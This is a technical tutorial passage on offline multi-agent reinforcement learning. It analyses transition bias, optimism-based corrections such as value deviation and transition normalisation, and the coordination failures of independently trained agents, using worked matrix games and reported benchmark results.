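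For an independent team, the builder should make these measurements for each agent. Suppose one agent chose evenly among five actions, and another took the same action 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. With uniform $\mu$, the penalty leaves the first agent's values unchanged but lowers the value of each of the second agent's rare actions by $7\alpha$. A single $\alpha$ can therefore leave one agent unconstrained and make another imitate its data. If the agents have separate networks, each can have its own $\alpha$.

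## Correcting for teammates who will behave differently

A conservative penalty or an action constraint keeps each agent close to its own recorded actions, but transition bias remains because the agent's values are still averages over how its teammates behaved in the data.

### Transition bias

Jiang and Lu define the problem with two probabilities. For agent $i$, let $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ be its teammates' actions, $\beta_{-i}$ their behaviour policies and $\pi_{-i}$ the policies they will have learned. In the dataset, taking action $a_i$ in state $s$ leads to the next state $s'$ with probability

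$$P_{\text{data}}(s' \mid s,a_i)=\sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}P(s' \mid s,a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\,\beta_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i} \mid s).$$

Once the learned policies act, the probability is

$$P_{\text{act}}(s' \mid s,a_i)=\sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}P(s' \mid s,a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\,\pi_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i} \mid s).$$

$P_{\text{data}}$ and $P_{\text{act}}$ use the same environment rule, $P(s' \mid s,a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})$, and differ only in the weights on the teammates' actions. Transition bias is the gap between the two, and it disappears if the teammates keep their old policies or if their actions do not affect the outcome.

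More data does not remove this error. In the lifting example, suppose the reward is 1 if both robots lift and 0 otherwise, and the second robot lifted in 10% of the recorded runs. As the dataset grows, the first robot's estimated value for lifting approaches 0.1, with a standard error of 0.03 for 100 records and 0.003 for 10,000. If the second robot learns to lift every time, the true value is 1, so the estimate is wrong by about 0.9 with either dataset.

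### A game in which both agents choose wrongly

Jiang and Lu illustrate the effect with a one-step game. Agent 1 chooses the row, agent 2 chooses the column, and both receive the payoff in the cell. The percentages are how often each agent chose each action in the data.

| | Left (40%) | Right (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Top (80%)** | 1 | 5 |
| **Bottom (20%)** | 6 | 1 |

Each agent averages over the other's recorded choices. For agent 1, top is worth $0.4\times1+0.6\times5=3.4$ and bottom is worth $0.4\times6+0.6\times1=3.0$. For agent 2, left is worth $0.8\times1+0.2\times6=2.0$ and right is worth $0.8\times5+0.2\times1=4.2$. They choose top and right, which gives a reward of 5, and miss the reward of 6 for bottom and left. The data include every action and all four averages are correct, but the best combination makes up only 8% of the records.

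A CQL penalty makes this worse. In the tabular case with a uniform $\mu$, it changes each value by $-\alpha(0.5/\beta-1)$, where $\beta$ is the action's share of the data. For agent 1, the value of top rises by $0.375\alpha$ and the value of bottom falls by $1.5\alpha$, so the gap between them grows from 0.4 to $0.4+1.875\alpha$. With an $\alpha$ of 1, top is valued at 3.78 and bottom at 1.50. The penalty also widens the gap against agent 2's good action, but only by $0.417\alpha$.

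The agents would not reach the payoff of 6 even if the transition bias were removed exactly. Agent 2 now always plays right, so top is worth 5 to agent 1 and bottom is worth 1. Agent 1 plays top, so right is worth 5 to agent 2 and left is worth 1. Neither agent can gain by changing its action alone, so top and right form an equilibrium. To reach the better equilibrium, each agent must assume that its partner will choose well, which is a stronger assumption than that the partner will act as it has learned to.

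### Value deviation and transition normalisation

Jiang and Lu propose two changes to the recorded transition probabilities. Value deviation builds in optimism about teammates. It multiplies the probability of each next state by

$$1+\frac{V_i(s')-\bar V_i}{|\bar V_i|},$$

where $V_i(s')$ is the agent's highest estimated value in $s'$ and $\bar V_i$ is the average of $V_i$ over the next states that followed $s$ and $a_i$. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. When values are positive, the factor is simply $V_i(s')/\bar V_i$, so a next state worth twice the average counts twice as much as before. The reasoning is that teammates who learn will reach good states more often than they did in the data.

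Transition normalisation gives every distinct next state that followed $s$ and $a_i$ the same probability, however often it occurred. It addresses disagreement between agents. Each agent's data reflects a different set of teammates, so agents may value the same state differently and then aim for different states. Jiang and Lu prove that the agents' state values agree if their learned actions give the same next-state probabilities in every state. Normalisation makes those probabilities match only if the agents' data contains the same next states, which Jiang and Lu acknowledge is a strong assumption.

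In the game, the payoffs serve as the values of the next states. For the action top, value deviation multiplies the weights 0.4 and 0.6 by their payoffs, giving $0.4\times1=0.4$ and $0.6\times5=3$. Dividing these by their total gives probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88, which make the new value of top 4.53. The other actions work the same way.

| Correction | Top | Bottom | Left | Right | Agents choose | Payoff |
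|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.40 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 4.20 | Top, right | 5 |
| Value deviation | 4.53 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 4.81 | Bottom, right | 1 |
| Transition normalisation | 3.00 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.00 | Bottom, left | 6 |
| Both | 4.33 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 4.33 | Bottom, left | 6 |

Value deviation alone makes the team worse off. It changes agent 1's choice but not agent 2's, because agent 1 chose bottom so rarely that agent 2's data contains few examples of the 6. With both corrections, the agents choose the best combination and both estimate the state's value at 5.29.

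Normalisation alone, which Jiang and Lu do not report for this game, also reaches a payoff of 6, so the game does not show that optimism is needed. Optimism is needed if the payoff for top and left is 3 instead of 1, because normalisation alone then leads the agents to top and left, while both corrections together still lead to 6.

The benefit also depends on every agent using the corrections. In the original game, if only agent 1 uses them, agent 1 plays bottom while agent 2 plays right, and the payoff falls from 5 to 1. The same happens if only agent 2 uses them. If agent 2 does not learn and keeps its recorded policy, a corrected agent 1 earns 3.0 on average instead of 3.4. This matters for the competing companies that motivated the method, since none of them can check how the others trained their vehicles.

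### Applying the corrections as weights

A learner cannot edit transition probabilities directly, but weighting some records more than others has the same effect on the expected target. In Jiang and Lu's version, one update for agent $i$ works as follows.

1. Draw a batch of records $(s,a_i,r,s')$ and compute the target $y_i=r+\gamma V_i(s')$ with the target networks.
2. Estimate the average next-state value as $\bar V_i=(\bar Q_i(s,a_i)-r)/\gamma$, where $\bar Q_i$ is the target network. This avoids having to find every next state that followed the same action.
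3. Compute the value-deviation weight $\lambda_{\text{vd}}$ and limit it to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. The setting $\epsilon$ is called the optimism level.
4. Compute the normalisation weight $\lambda_{\text{tn}}$, an estimate of $1/P_{\text{data}}(s' \mid s,a_i)$.
5. Minimise $\lambda_{\text{tn}}\lambda_{\text{vd}}\,(Q_i(s,a_i)-y_i)^2$, with the base algorithm's usual protection against unfamiliar actions.

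Substituting the estimate from step 2 into the definition of value deviation gives

$$\lambda_{\text{vd}}=1+\frac{y_i-\bar Q_i(s,a_i)}{|\bar Q_i(s,a_i)-r|}.$$

The numerator is the ordinary learning error. A record that turned out better than predicted gets a weight above 1, and one that turned out worse gets a weight below 1. So the method closely resembles hysteretic Q-learning, a 2007 online method that learns more slowly from results that are worse than expected than from those that are better.

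The formula also creates two risks. First, if the next state's value is an overestimate, the target is too high, the error is positive, and the record gets extra weight. The correction can therefore make inflated values grow faster, so it needs a base algorithm that controls them. Second, when $\bar Q_i-r$ is close to zero, the weight can become enormous or negative. Limiting the weight with an $\epsilon$ below 1 keeps it from becoming either.

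The normalisation weight is harder to compute, because in continuous tasks almost every next state is unique and counting is impossible. Jiang and Lu instead train two generative models of the agent's action, one given the state and the other given both the state and the next state, and use the ratio of their densities. If the models represent conditional densities, this ratio is $p(a_i \mid s)/p(a_i \mid s,s')$, which equals $p(s' \mid s)/p(s' \mid s,a_i)$ by Bayes' rule. The denominator is as intended, but the numerator gives more weight to next states that are common from $s$ regardless of the agent's action. The weights fell between 0.2 and 1.4 for almost all samples, so in practice the method only partly evens out the probabilities.

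The weights also change how much each state-action pair counts overall. This makes no difference with a plain table of values, but it matters with a CQL penalty, because the penalty stays the same while the squared error beside it grows or shrinks. Anyone adding the corrections to a tuned CQL baseline should therefore check $\alpha$ again. In the game, if the fully corrected values replace the targets in the tabular formula, an $\alpha$ above about 0.51 makes agent 1 switch back to top.

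An action constraint can also cancel the correction. For discrete BCQ, the listed threshold appears to be 0.6 divided by the number of actions, which is 0.3 for two actions. Agent 1 chose bottom in only 20% of the records, so this threshold would exclude bottom no matter how high its corrected value was.

### Results on simulated robots

Jiang and Lu tested the corrections on four simulated robots whose joints are divided among several agents. Each agent had its own dataset of a million transitions, which did not include its teammates' actions. Of the transitions, 20% came from early training. In 35%, the agent followed an intermediate policy while its teammates followed expert ones, and in another 35% the roles were reversed. In the last 10%, all agents followed expert policies. Jiang and Lu added the corrections to BCQ, an action-constraint method, and the combined method is called MABCQ.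 The table gives normalised scores, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Robot | BCQ | With value deviation | With normalisation | With both (MABCQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 13.4 ± 5.2 | 13.3 ± 4.8 | 13.4 ± 6.5 | 17.6 ± 3.3 |
| Walker | 28.8 ± 14.4 | 50.1 ± 11.0 | 41.2 ± 17.8 | 54.4 ± 5.6 |
| Hopper | 18.0 ± 3.4 | 34.1 ± 8.2 | 19.8 ± 8.7 | 43.1 ± 14.2 |
| Ant | 51.5 ± 12.7 | 59.7 ± 4.9 | 62.9 ± 2.1 | 60.5 ± 3.6 |

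Averaged over the robots, BCQ scored 27.9. Adding value deviation alone raised this to 39.3, adding normalisation alone raised it to 34.3, and adding both raised it to 43.9. Most of the gain came from the optimism that value deviation introduces. The improvements on Walker and Hopper are convincing, but the small differences between versions on Ant and HalfCheetah are not, because there were only five runs and their scores varied widely.

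The data also suited the method, which assumes that teammates will improve. In a third of each dataset, weaker teammates held back an expert agent, so this assumption was usually right. Unconstrained DDPG had failed on the same robots, so the corrections matter only once the learner can handle unfamiliar actions.

Jiang and Lu also measured how much the agents' value estimates differed. On HalfCheetah, adding normalisation to value deviation cut the average difference from 412 to 44. On Hopper the difference barely changed, from 25.4 to 24.2, although the score rose from 34.1 to 43.1. Better agreement may therefore explain the gain on HalfCheetah but is unlikely to explain the gain on Hopper. The error in the estimates, measured against actual returns, fell on three robots and stayed about the same on HalfCheetah, at 98 compared with 97. That measure averages the values over agents first,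 so one agent's overestimate can cancel out another's underestimate.

The best optimism level varied by robot. Jiang and Lu used 0.48 for Walker, 0.64 for Ant and 0.80 for the other two. They found that performance was robust to the choice of level in a small two-agent game, but a builder without a simulator has no direct way to choose the level.

### Results on StarCraft by type of data

The StarCraft experiments are closer to the discrete baseline because they include independent CQL. Jiang and Lu used four scenarios (3m, 8m, 3s_vs_3z and 3s_vs_4z) and four types of data, with 10,000 episodes in each dataset. The "medium" data here come from a mixture of medium and uniformly random policies. The rewards below are averages over the four scenarios.

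| Data | BCQ | BCQ, corrected | CQL | CQL, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.2 | 5.2 | 8.2 | 9.4 |
| Medium | 4.1 | 7.4 | 10.5 | 11.3 |
| Replay | 13.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| Expert | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.8 | 15.9 |

The gains shrink as the data improve, as expected if they come from correcting transition bias. Teammates that act randomly in the dataset will change a great deal during training. Expert teammates act almost deterministically, and conservative learners mostly copy them, so $P_{\text{data}}$ and $P_{\text{act}}$ are nearly the same.

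For CQL, though, almost all of the average gain on random data comes from 3m, where the reward rose from 9.3 to 13.5. The average over the other three scenarios rose only from 7.8 to 8.0. On 3s_vs_4z, the corrections lowered the reward for both random data (from 6.7 to 5.7) and medium data (from 6.8 to 6.1). The choice of base algorithm mattered more than the corrections, since plain CQL beat corrected BCQ on every type of data. Someone with a working CQL baseline can expect a modest and uneven improvement.

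The corrections helped by different amounts in two other experiments. The first was a game designed to have strong transition bias, in which two agents on a line earned the most by both moving to the centre, and their data came from random movement. Adding the corrections to TD3+BC raised the reward from 38.9 to 46.5 when each agent saw both positions, and from 20.7 to 31.4 when it saw only its own. In the second, Jiang and Lu split twelve standard single-agent robot datasets among several agents. The corrections raised the average normalised score only from 51.2 to 53.0, but a single agent controlling all the joints reached 55.0, so there was little left to gain.

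On two StarCraft replay datasets, the corrected CQL learners were also competitive with MAICQ, which trains centrally. The correction increased the time for one update from 10 to 18 milliseconds with BCQ, and from 3 to 4 milliseconds with TD3+BC.

### Bad luck looks like a bad teammate

An agent that does not see its teammates' actions cannot tell why an action sometimes turned out badly. Suppose one action gave a reward of 9 in half the records and 1 in the other half, while another always gave 6. The dataset would be the same whether the low rewards came from a teammate's mistakes or from chance. If they came from mistakes that the teammate will stop making, the first action will be worth 9. If they came from chance, it is worth 5, and the agent should take the second action, which always gives 6.

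Value deviation always treats the difference as a teammate's doing. It values the gamble at $(9^2+1^2)/(9+1)=8.2$ and takes it, for an average loss of 1. In general, with positive values, it replaces the average $\bar V$ with

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[V^2]}{\mathbb{E}[V]}=\bar V+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\bar V},$$

so it pays a bonus for variation, whatever its source. Limiting the weights does not solve this. At 0.48, the lowest optimism level in the robot experiments, the weights on the two outcomes are 1.48 and 0.52, and the gamble is still worth 6.92.

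Normalisation can make the error much larger. If the payoff of 9 occurred in only 1% of the records, the gamble's true expected value is 1.08, and value deviation alone gives 1.67. Applying exact normalisation first treats the two outcomes as equally likely, so the combined value is again 8.2 and the agent chooses the gamble over a certain 6.

Oddly, the value-weighted average can also lower an action's value when a bad outcome improves. With both corrections, outcomes of 1 and 5 give an action a value of 4.33. If the 1 becomes a 2, the value falls to 4.14 because the weaker outcome now gets more weight.

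Researchers who study online learning have long known about this weakness of optimism. Jiang, Su and Lu (2024), in *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods whose agents never see their teammates' actions. Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000, never lowers an estimate. It finds the best joint policy in deterministic environments but fails in stochastic ones. Hysteretic Q-learning, which lowers estimates but multiplies those updates by some $\lambda$ below 1, is more robust to randomness.

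Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give optimism a firmer basis. They replace the average over teammates' actions with

$$\frac{1}{\omega}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\omega V}\big],$$

where a larger $\omega$ gives good outcomes more influence and an $\omega$ near zero gives the ordinary average. With full information, their method is optimistic only about the agents' choices and averages normally over the environment's randomness. The version in which each agent learns alone assumes deterministic transitions, since such an agent cannot separate the two.

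Both methods have a setting for the amount of optimism. Applying them to the recorded frequencies gives the following thresholds for how much optimism is needed in the matrix game and how much is tolerable in the gamble.

| Method | Game pays 5 | Game pays 1 | Game pays 6 | Agent takes the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteretic, weight $\lambda$ on bad surprises | $\lambda$ above 0.38 | 0.07 to 0.38 | below 0.07 | below 0.6 |
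| Risk-seeking, strength $\omega$ | $\omega$ below 0.3 | 0.3 to 1.4 | above 1.4 | above 0.13 |

No setting of either method both solves the game and avoids the gamble. In the game, moderate optimism is worse than none because it changes one agent's choice before the other's. Someone who increases optimism gradually and stops when results get worse would therefore stop too early.

There is evidence that optimism helps online, though some of the gains are small. In a small grid task, Zhang and colleagues found that optimistic learners found the best meeting point, while ordinary learners settled on a safe one because the best had heavy penalties beside it. When two agents balanced a ball on a table, the best optimistic setting scored 169.2 and ordinary decentralised Q-learning scored 167.1. The main difference was reliability, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 4.1 over ten runs. These agents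 could try their policies together and correct a bad guess, which an offline team cannot do.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Value deviation changes the transition probabilities every time the values change, so the usual proof that Q-learning converges no longer applies. Jiang and Lu prove that the corrected update still has a unique fixed point, and converges to it, if all rewards are positive and

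$$\gamma<\frac{r_{\min}}{2r_{\max}-r_{\min}}.$$

At the discount of 0.99 used in the experiments, this requires $r_{\max}$ to exceed $r_{\min}$ by less than about 0.5%. For rewards between 1 and 6, as in the matrix game, the discount would have to be below 0.09.

Jiang and Lu answer that rewards can be rescaled. In tasks of fixed length, multiplying every reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the task's optimal policy unchanged, and a large enough constant brings $r_{\min}$ as close to $r_{\max}$, in relative terms, as the theorem needs. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the values need not diverge when it is broken, and the experiments worked without meeting it in any obvious way.

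But adding the constant changes the algorithm, because value deviation depends on ratios between values, and adding the same large number to all of them brings those ratios close to 1. Satisfying the theorem in the matrix game would require adding about 990 to every payoff. With value deviation alone, agent 1's values would then be 3.404 and 3.006 after subtracting the constant, and the agents would return to top and right. With both corrections they would still reach 6, but only because of normalisation. For rewards between 0 and 1, the necessary constant is about 198, and no value-deviation weight could then differ from 1 by more than roughly 0.5%.

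The theorem therefore guarantees convergence only for a version of the method with almost no optimism. The argument also requires episodes of fixed length, because if a battle ends when one side is dead, adding a constant to the reward at every step rewards the agents for prolonging it. Anyone implementing the method should keep the original rewards and monitor the values for divergence, as with any other offline learner.

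### Teammates with unequal skill

Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Good Trajectories in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it is unrealistic to assume everyone on a recorded team was about equally good, as dataset labels such as "medium" suggest. For example, if two workers operate two robot arms that lift one object, one worker may be much more proficient, and the shared reward does not show which.

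They built datasets of this kind by training teams online, sorting the saved policies into random, medium and expert groups, and drawing each agent's policy from a chosen group. In one dataset for 8m, one marine played randomly beside seven experts. The average return was 9.9, compared with 14 to 20 for all-expert teams. The random teammate therefore makes the seven experts' good actions look poor in the data. This is a form of transition bias that optimism should reduce.

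The random marine, by contrast, tried many actions beside skilled teammates, so the averages in its records describe a team much like the one it should join. A learner that stays close to the recorded actions cannot benefit from this, because it copies the random choices. Tian and colleagues saw this with ICQ, which learns from reweighted recorded actions. On data from a team with one medium agent and two random ones, ICQ did worse than a fully medium team.

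One remedy, called Shared Individual Trajectories, has three stages. A network first learns to split the team reward into each agent's contribution, based on that agent's observation and action. The method then ranks each agent's episodes by estimated contribution and pools them among agents of the same type, so that a marine with poor episodes can learn from a good marine's. Finally, it trains the policies mainly on the highest-ranked episodes, giving more weight to those whose estimated contribution is more certain.

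Over twelve StarCraft datasets with unequal teammates, the recorded teams averaged 6.2, ICQ 9.3 and the new method 13.6. On data from equally skilled teammates, the new method did about as well as ICQ, so its advantage seems to come from handling the inequality. Randomly swapping observations and actions among agents did not help ICQ, because every record still had the same team reward. For the same reason, a shared network is unlikely to solve the problem for an independent baseline.

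The method needs joint records to split the reward, and its critics take every agent's observations as input, so it is not independent learning. It also needs at least one competent agent of each type. Tian and colleagues compare it with a baseline called "MABCQ", which is BCQ with value decomposition and is unrelated to Jiang and Lu's corrections.

### Options when only individual records exist

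In 2024, Jiang and colleagues still listed offline learning without any shared information as an open question and named only two methods for it, MABCQ and OTC. OTC uses a limited amount of online experience to correct the recorded transition probabilities. Where collecting that experience is possible, this is the most direct remedy, because the correction is based on what the new teammates do instead of a guess.

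Newer offline methods tend to require more information. Partial action replacement, from Jin and Montana, needs a dataset of joint actions. *CODA* (2026) identifies the same difficulty, that agents in a fixed dataset cannot adapt to one another, but trains with centralised critics. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) also uses centralised training to produce policies that act separately. Companies that hold only their own vehicles' records cannot use any of these methods.

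Best possible Q-learning, an online method described by Jiang and colleagues, considers several possible sets of transition probabilities, each produced by different teammate behaviour, and keeps the highest average value among them. It can find the best joint policy even in a random environment if it samples every possible set. An offline version would need each record labelled with the teammates that produced it, so adding these labels during data collection may be a simple improvement.

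Even a label for the group of teammates present would help distinguish luck from the teammates' influence in the gamble. The action would average 5 with every group if the payoffs of 9 and 1 were chance, but might average 9 with one group and 1 with another if they depended on the teammates. An agent could then be optimistic about which group its future teammates will resemble without being optimistic about luck. Each group would need enough records for a reliable average, since the highest of several noisy averages is likely to be an overestimate.

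## Testing whether separately learned policies work together

Independently trained agents can choose actions that do not work together even when their value estimates are stable, suitably conservative and corrected for transition bias. Small games are best for studying this failure because we can work out by hand what each agent will learn and what reward the team will receive.

### A game with two right answers

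In the XOR game, two agents each choose A or B once. The team earns 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose the same. Suppose half the records in a dataset are (A, B) and half are (B, A), as they might be if the dataset merged two teams with opposite habits.

In the data, agent 1 always received a reward of 1, whether it chose A or B, so it learns a value of exactly 1 for both actions. Agent 2 does the same. If each agent breaks the tie at random, they choose different actions half the time and earn 0.5 on average. If both take the first action in the list, as much software does when values are equal, they both choose A and earn nothing. A shared tie-breaking rule is therefore the worst possible rule here, although it helps the robots that must use the same doorway.

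More data cannot help, because the estimates are already exact averages. A penalty on rare actions has no effect either, because each agent chose A and B equally often.

The error lies in what the average measures. Agent 1 learns

$$Q_1(A)=\sum_{a_2}P(a_2 \mid a_1=A)\,r(A,a_2)=1,$$

because agent 2 always chose B in the records where agent 1 chose A. Once the agents act separately, agent 2's choice no longer depends on agent 1's, and the value of A is

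$$\sum_{a_2}P(a_2)\,r(A,a_2)=0.5.$$

The learner wrongly treats a correlation in the data as an effect of its own action. Transition bias arises only when teammates change their behaviour, but this value is wrong even if agent 2 keeps choosing A and B as often as before.

Something must have caused the correlation, such as each team's habit or a signal both agents saw. If the learned policies can observe that cause, they can coordinate on it too. A label in each observation identifying the team that produced the record would be enough. The correlation does harm when its cause is missing from the agents' histories.

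Adding examples of failure to the dataset can make the result worse. *AlberDICE* (Matsunaga, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of the game called Penalty XOR, in which (B, B) has a payoff of −2. One of its datasets contains equal parts of (A, A), which earns 0, and (A, B) and (B, A), which each earn 1. In each agent's records, A averages 0.5 and B averages 1, so both agents choose B and the payoff is −2. By the tabular formula for CQL with a uniform $\mu$, A is worth $0.5+0.25\alpha$ and B is worth $1-0.5\alpha$. Above an $\alpha$ of about 0.67, both agents switch to A and earn 0, so no setting of $\alpha$ earns the payoff of 1 that they would get by choosing different actions.

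Value decomposition fails on the same three records even though its training loss is zero. If A is worth 0 and B is worth 1 for each agent, the sums match all the recorded rewards. But the highest sum is 2, for (B, B), so the agents choose the one pair missing from the data.

### Best response to the data

A centralised critic can represent the XOR payoffs correctly, but whether the agents coordinate depends on how the learner uses it to update their policies. In *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL*, Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues (2024) examine the usual way of training policies with such a critic, which they call best response under data. To update one agent, the learner gives the critic that agent's new action together with its teammates' recorded actions. Each agent therefore learns to respond to what its teammates did in the data, even if their current policies act differently.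 MADDPG, the centralised version of OMAR and CFCQL's policy update for continuous actions all work this way.

Their simplest example is a game in which two agents choose numbers $x$ and $y$ and the reward is the product $xy$. To remove any doubt about the quality of the critic, they give the learner the exact reward function. The direction that increases the reward fastest from the current policies is $(y, x)$. Each agent should move towards its partner's current sign, so that both end up positive or both negative. Under best response to the data, the direction is instead

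$$(\bar{y},\,\bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the average recorded actions. This direction is the same wherever the policies currently are.

Tilbury and colleagues drew a dataset uniformly between −1 and 1, which covers every combination of signs. By chance, its means were −0.02 for $x$ and 0.04 for $y$, so the first agent always increases $x$ and the second always decreases $y$. If both start at 0.5, where the reward is 0.25, the correct update would raise both. But $y$ falls through zero while $x$ rises, and the reward $xy$ becomes negative. Three different starting points all led towards the same low-reward corner.

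A larger sample would bring both means closer to zero, but they would still have opposite signs half the time because the draws are independent and the distribution is symmetric.

An independent critic would have given the same result. When the recorded actions are independent of each other, agent 1's critic learns the value $\bar{y}x$, which also has slope $\bar{y}$. The centralised critic models the whole reward surface, but the policy update averages its slope over the teammate's recorded actions.

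The centralised critic corrects the independent learner's value of 1 for A. In the XOR game with all four payoffs known, averaging over agent 2's recorded choices gives A a value of 0.5, which is right for a partner that chooses at random. But B is also worth 0.5, so the tie remains and the team is no better coordinated.

The same update causes far fewer problems in online learning. Tilbury and colleagues trained MADDPG online on the product game with replay buffers of increasing size. With the smallest buffer, the sampled actions were close to those of the current policies, and learning followed the best path. Larger buffers led to worse paths, but new experience eventually led the agents to a good outcome in every case.

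### When more varied data makes the policy worse

The requirements on the data become stricter as the reward depends more on how the actions combine. If the reward is $x+y$, best response to the data is always correct. If it is $-(x-y)^2$, which is highest when the agents choose the same number, $x$ converges to $\bar{y}$ and $y$ converges to $\bar{x}$. Agents that averaged 0.5 and −0.5 in the data would then learn to choose −0.5 and 0.5, which are just as far apart.

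In the game that Tilbury and colleagues call Twin Peaks, the reward is

$$R=-A(x^2+y^2)-B(xy)^2+Cxy,$$

with $A=1$, $B=4$ and $C=5$ in their experiments. It has two equally good maxima, at $x=y=0.612$ and at $x=y=-0.612$. Under best response to the data, the first agent's average gradient is

$$-2Ax-2Bx(\bar{y}^2+\sigma_y^2)+C\bar{y},$$

where $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of the second agent's recorded actions. Learning stops where this is zero:

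$$x^*=\frac{C\bar{y}}{2A+2B(\bar{y}^2+\sigma_y^2)}.$$

The spread of the teammate's actions appears only in the denominator, so a larger spread always moves the learned action towards zero. The table gives the formula's results for datasets centred on the positive maximum for both agents.

| Standard deviation of recorded actions | Learned action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.612 | 0.563 |
| 0.25 | 0.557 | 0.546 |
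| 0.5 | 0.437 | 0.428 |
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.154 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.020 |

Each agent learns to act as if its partner might choose any action, although its actual partner has settled on one. If the data is centred on zero, both agents learn to choose 0 and earn no reward, whatever the spread. Moving the centre helps very little. With these coefficients, no dataset with a standard deviation above about 0.10 leads the agents to the maximum reward.

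More varied data usually helps a learner estimate values, and it still does here when the critic has to learn the reward. But the critic in this experiment was perfect, so the entire loss comes from the policy update. Gathering more random play to fix poor coordination may therefore improve a learned critic but harm the policies.

### Learning from records that match the current team

If stale teammates cause the problem, one remedy is to use the records in which the teammates behaved as they do now. Tilbury and colleagues sample records with a priority of

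$$\max\big(e^{-c\,d^2},\,\epsilon\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the recorded actions and those that the current policies would take, $c$ sets how fast the priority falls, and $\epsilon$ keeps distant records in occasional use. On Twin Peaks data centred on a maximum, MADDPG with this sampling found the maximum at every spread they tried. They report that it also helped on a two-agent HalfCheetah, but they note that a good distance measure is hard to design when there are many action dimensions.

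AlberDICE replaces the distance with a ratio of probabilities. It updates one agent at a time while the others stay fixed, and it resamples the data for agent $i$ in proportion to

$$\rho_i=\frac{\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j(a_j \mid s)}{\beta_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i} \mid s,a_i)}.$$

The numerator is the probability that the teammates would take their recorded actions now. The denominator is the probability that they took them in the data, given agent $i$'s action $a_i$. Conditioning the denominator on $a_i$ removes the correlation that misleads an independent learner.

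In the three-record dataset, suppose agent 2 currently chooses B 60% of the time. When agent 1 chose A in the data, agent 2 chose A and B equally often, so the two records get weights of $0.4/0.5=0.8$ and $0.6/0.5=1.2$, and the weighted average reward is 0.6. When agent 1 chose B, agent 2 always chose A, so that record gets a weight of 0.4 and contributes 0.4. Agent 1 now prefers A. When agent 2 updates next, agent 1 mostly chooses A, so agent 2 moves further towards B, and the two settle on (A, B).

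A further term penalises the team for moving away from the recorded distribution of joint actions. Matsunaga and colleagues prove that, for tasks small enough to store in a table, this procedure converges to a set of policies where no agent can increase the penalised reward by changing its own policy alone.

*Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via In-Sample Sequential Policy Optimization* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces InSPO, an algorithm that also updates agents one at a time. It shuffles the order each round, and each agent's values account for the teammates that have already changed. Its policy step reweights recorded actions, so it never has to evaluate an action outside the data.

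Both groups tested their methods on Penalty XOR and on Bridge, a small grid game in which two agents stand side by side on a bridge and each has to reach the far side. Only one can cross at a time, so they must both step left or both step right to let one cross first. The "optimal" dataset has 500 episodes from a mixture of the two perfect solutions, and the "mixed" dataset adds 500 episodes of random play. The table gives average returns over five runs. The best recorded behaviour in Bridge scores −1.26.

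| Method | Approach | XOR: AB, BA | XOR: AA, AB, BA | Bridge, optimal | Bridge, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Separate | 0.00 | 0.23 | −2.21 | −5.88 |
| OMAR | Independent | 1.00 | −2.00 | −6.01 | −6.01 |
| CFCQL | Value decomposition | −0.64 | −0.38 | −12.75 | −13.79 |
| OMIGA | Value decomposition | 0.00 | 0.21 | −9.87 | −13.45 |
| AlberDICE | One agent at a time | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.27 | −1.29 |
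| InSPO | One agent at a time | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.26 | −1.27 |

OMAR is the closest of these methods to the independent baseline, and its result of −2.00 matches the hand calculation exactly. On Bridge, it learned to send one agent left and the other right, so they collided, even when every recorded episode was perfect. The value-decomposition methods did even worse, which is consistent with the limits of CFCQL's mixing network.

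OMAR's perfect score on the first dataset is suspicious. Its values should be tied there, and random tie-breaking would succeed in all five runs only about 3% of the time. Some detail of the initialisation or the optimiser probably broke the tie consistently. A game that depends on a tie is therefore a weak test. The three-record dataset is a better one because its values clearly favour the wrong answer.

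Liu and colleagues also trained a version of InSPO that updates all the agents at once, and it failed to find a winning pair on the three-record dataset. Because the rest of the algorithm stayed the same, this is the clearest evidence that updating the agents in turn matters.

Updating agents in turn does not guarantee the best outcome. Liu and colleagues built a game with three actions in which matching gives a reward of 5, 10 or 20, depending on the action, and any mismatch gives −20. When the recorded agents chose the three actions equally often, every method except behaviour cloning reached 20. When each recorded agent chose the action worth 5 in 80% of cases, OMAR, CFCQL, OMIGA and AlberDICE all reached 5. Only InSPO reached 20, and it failed to do so without its entropy bonus, which favours actions rare in the data. The bonus resembles the optimism used against transition bias, and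 its strength is another setting that must be chosen without a simulator.

Some larger tasks benefit more from coordination than others. Matsunaga and colleagues gathered deliberately varied data for four scenarios in a football simulator. OMAR's success rate was 0% to 7%, compared with 24% to 70% for behaviour cloning and 36% to 83% for AlberDICE. On StarCraft, by contrast, CFCQL won 54% of battles on average and InSPO 55%, although CFCQL fails badly on XOR and Bridge. Liu and colleagues explain that StarCraft units have nearly the same local goals and that the game's rewards have few competing solutions. A good StarCraft score is therefore little evidence that a method can choose between conventions.

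### Practising in a learned model

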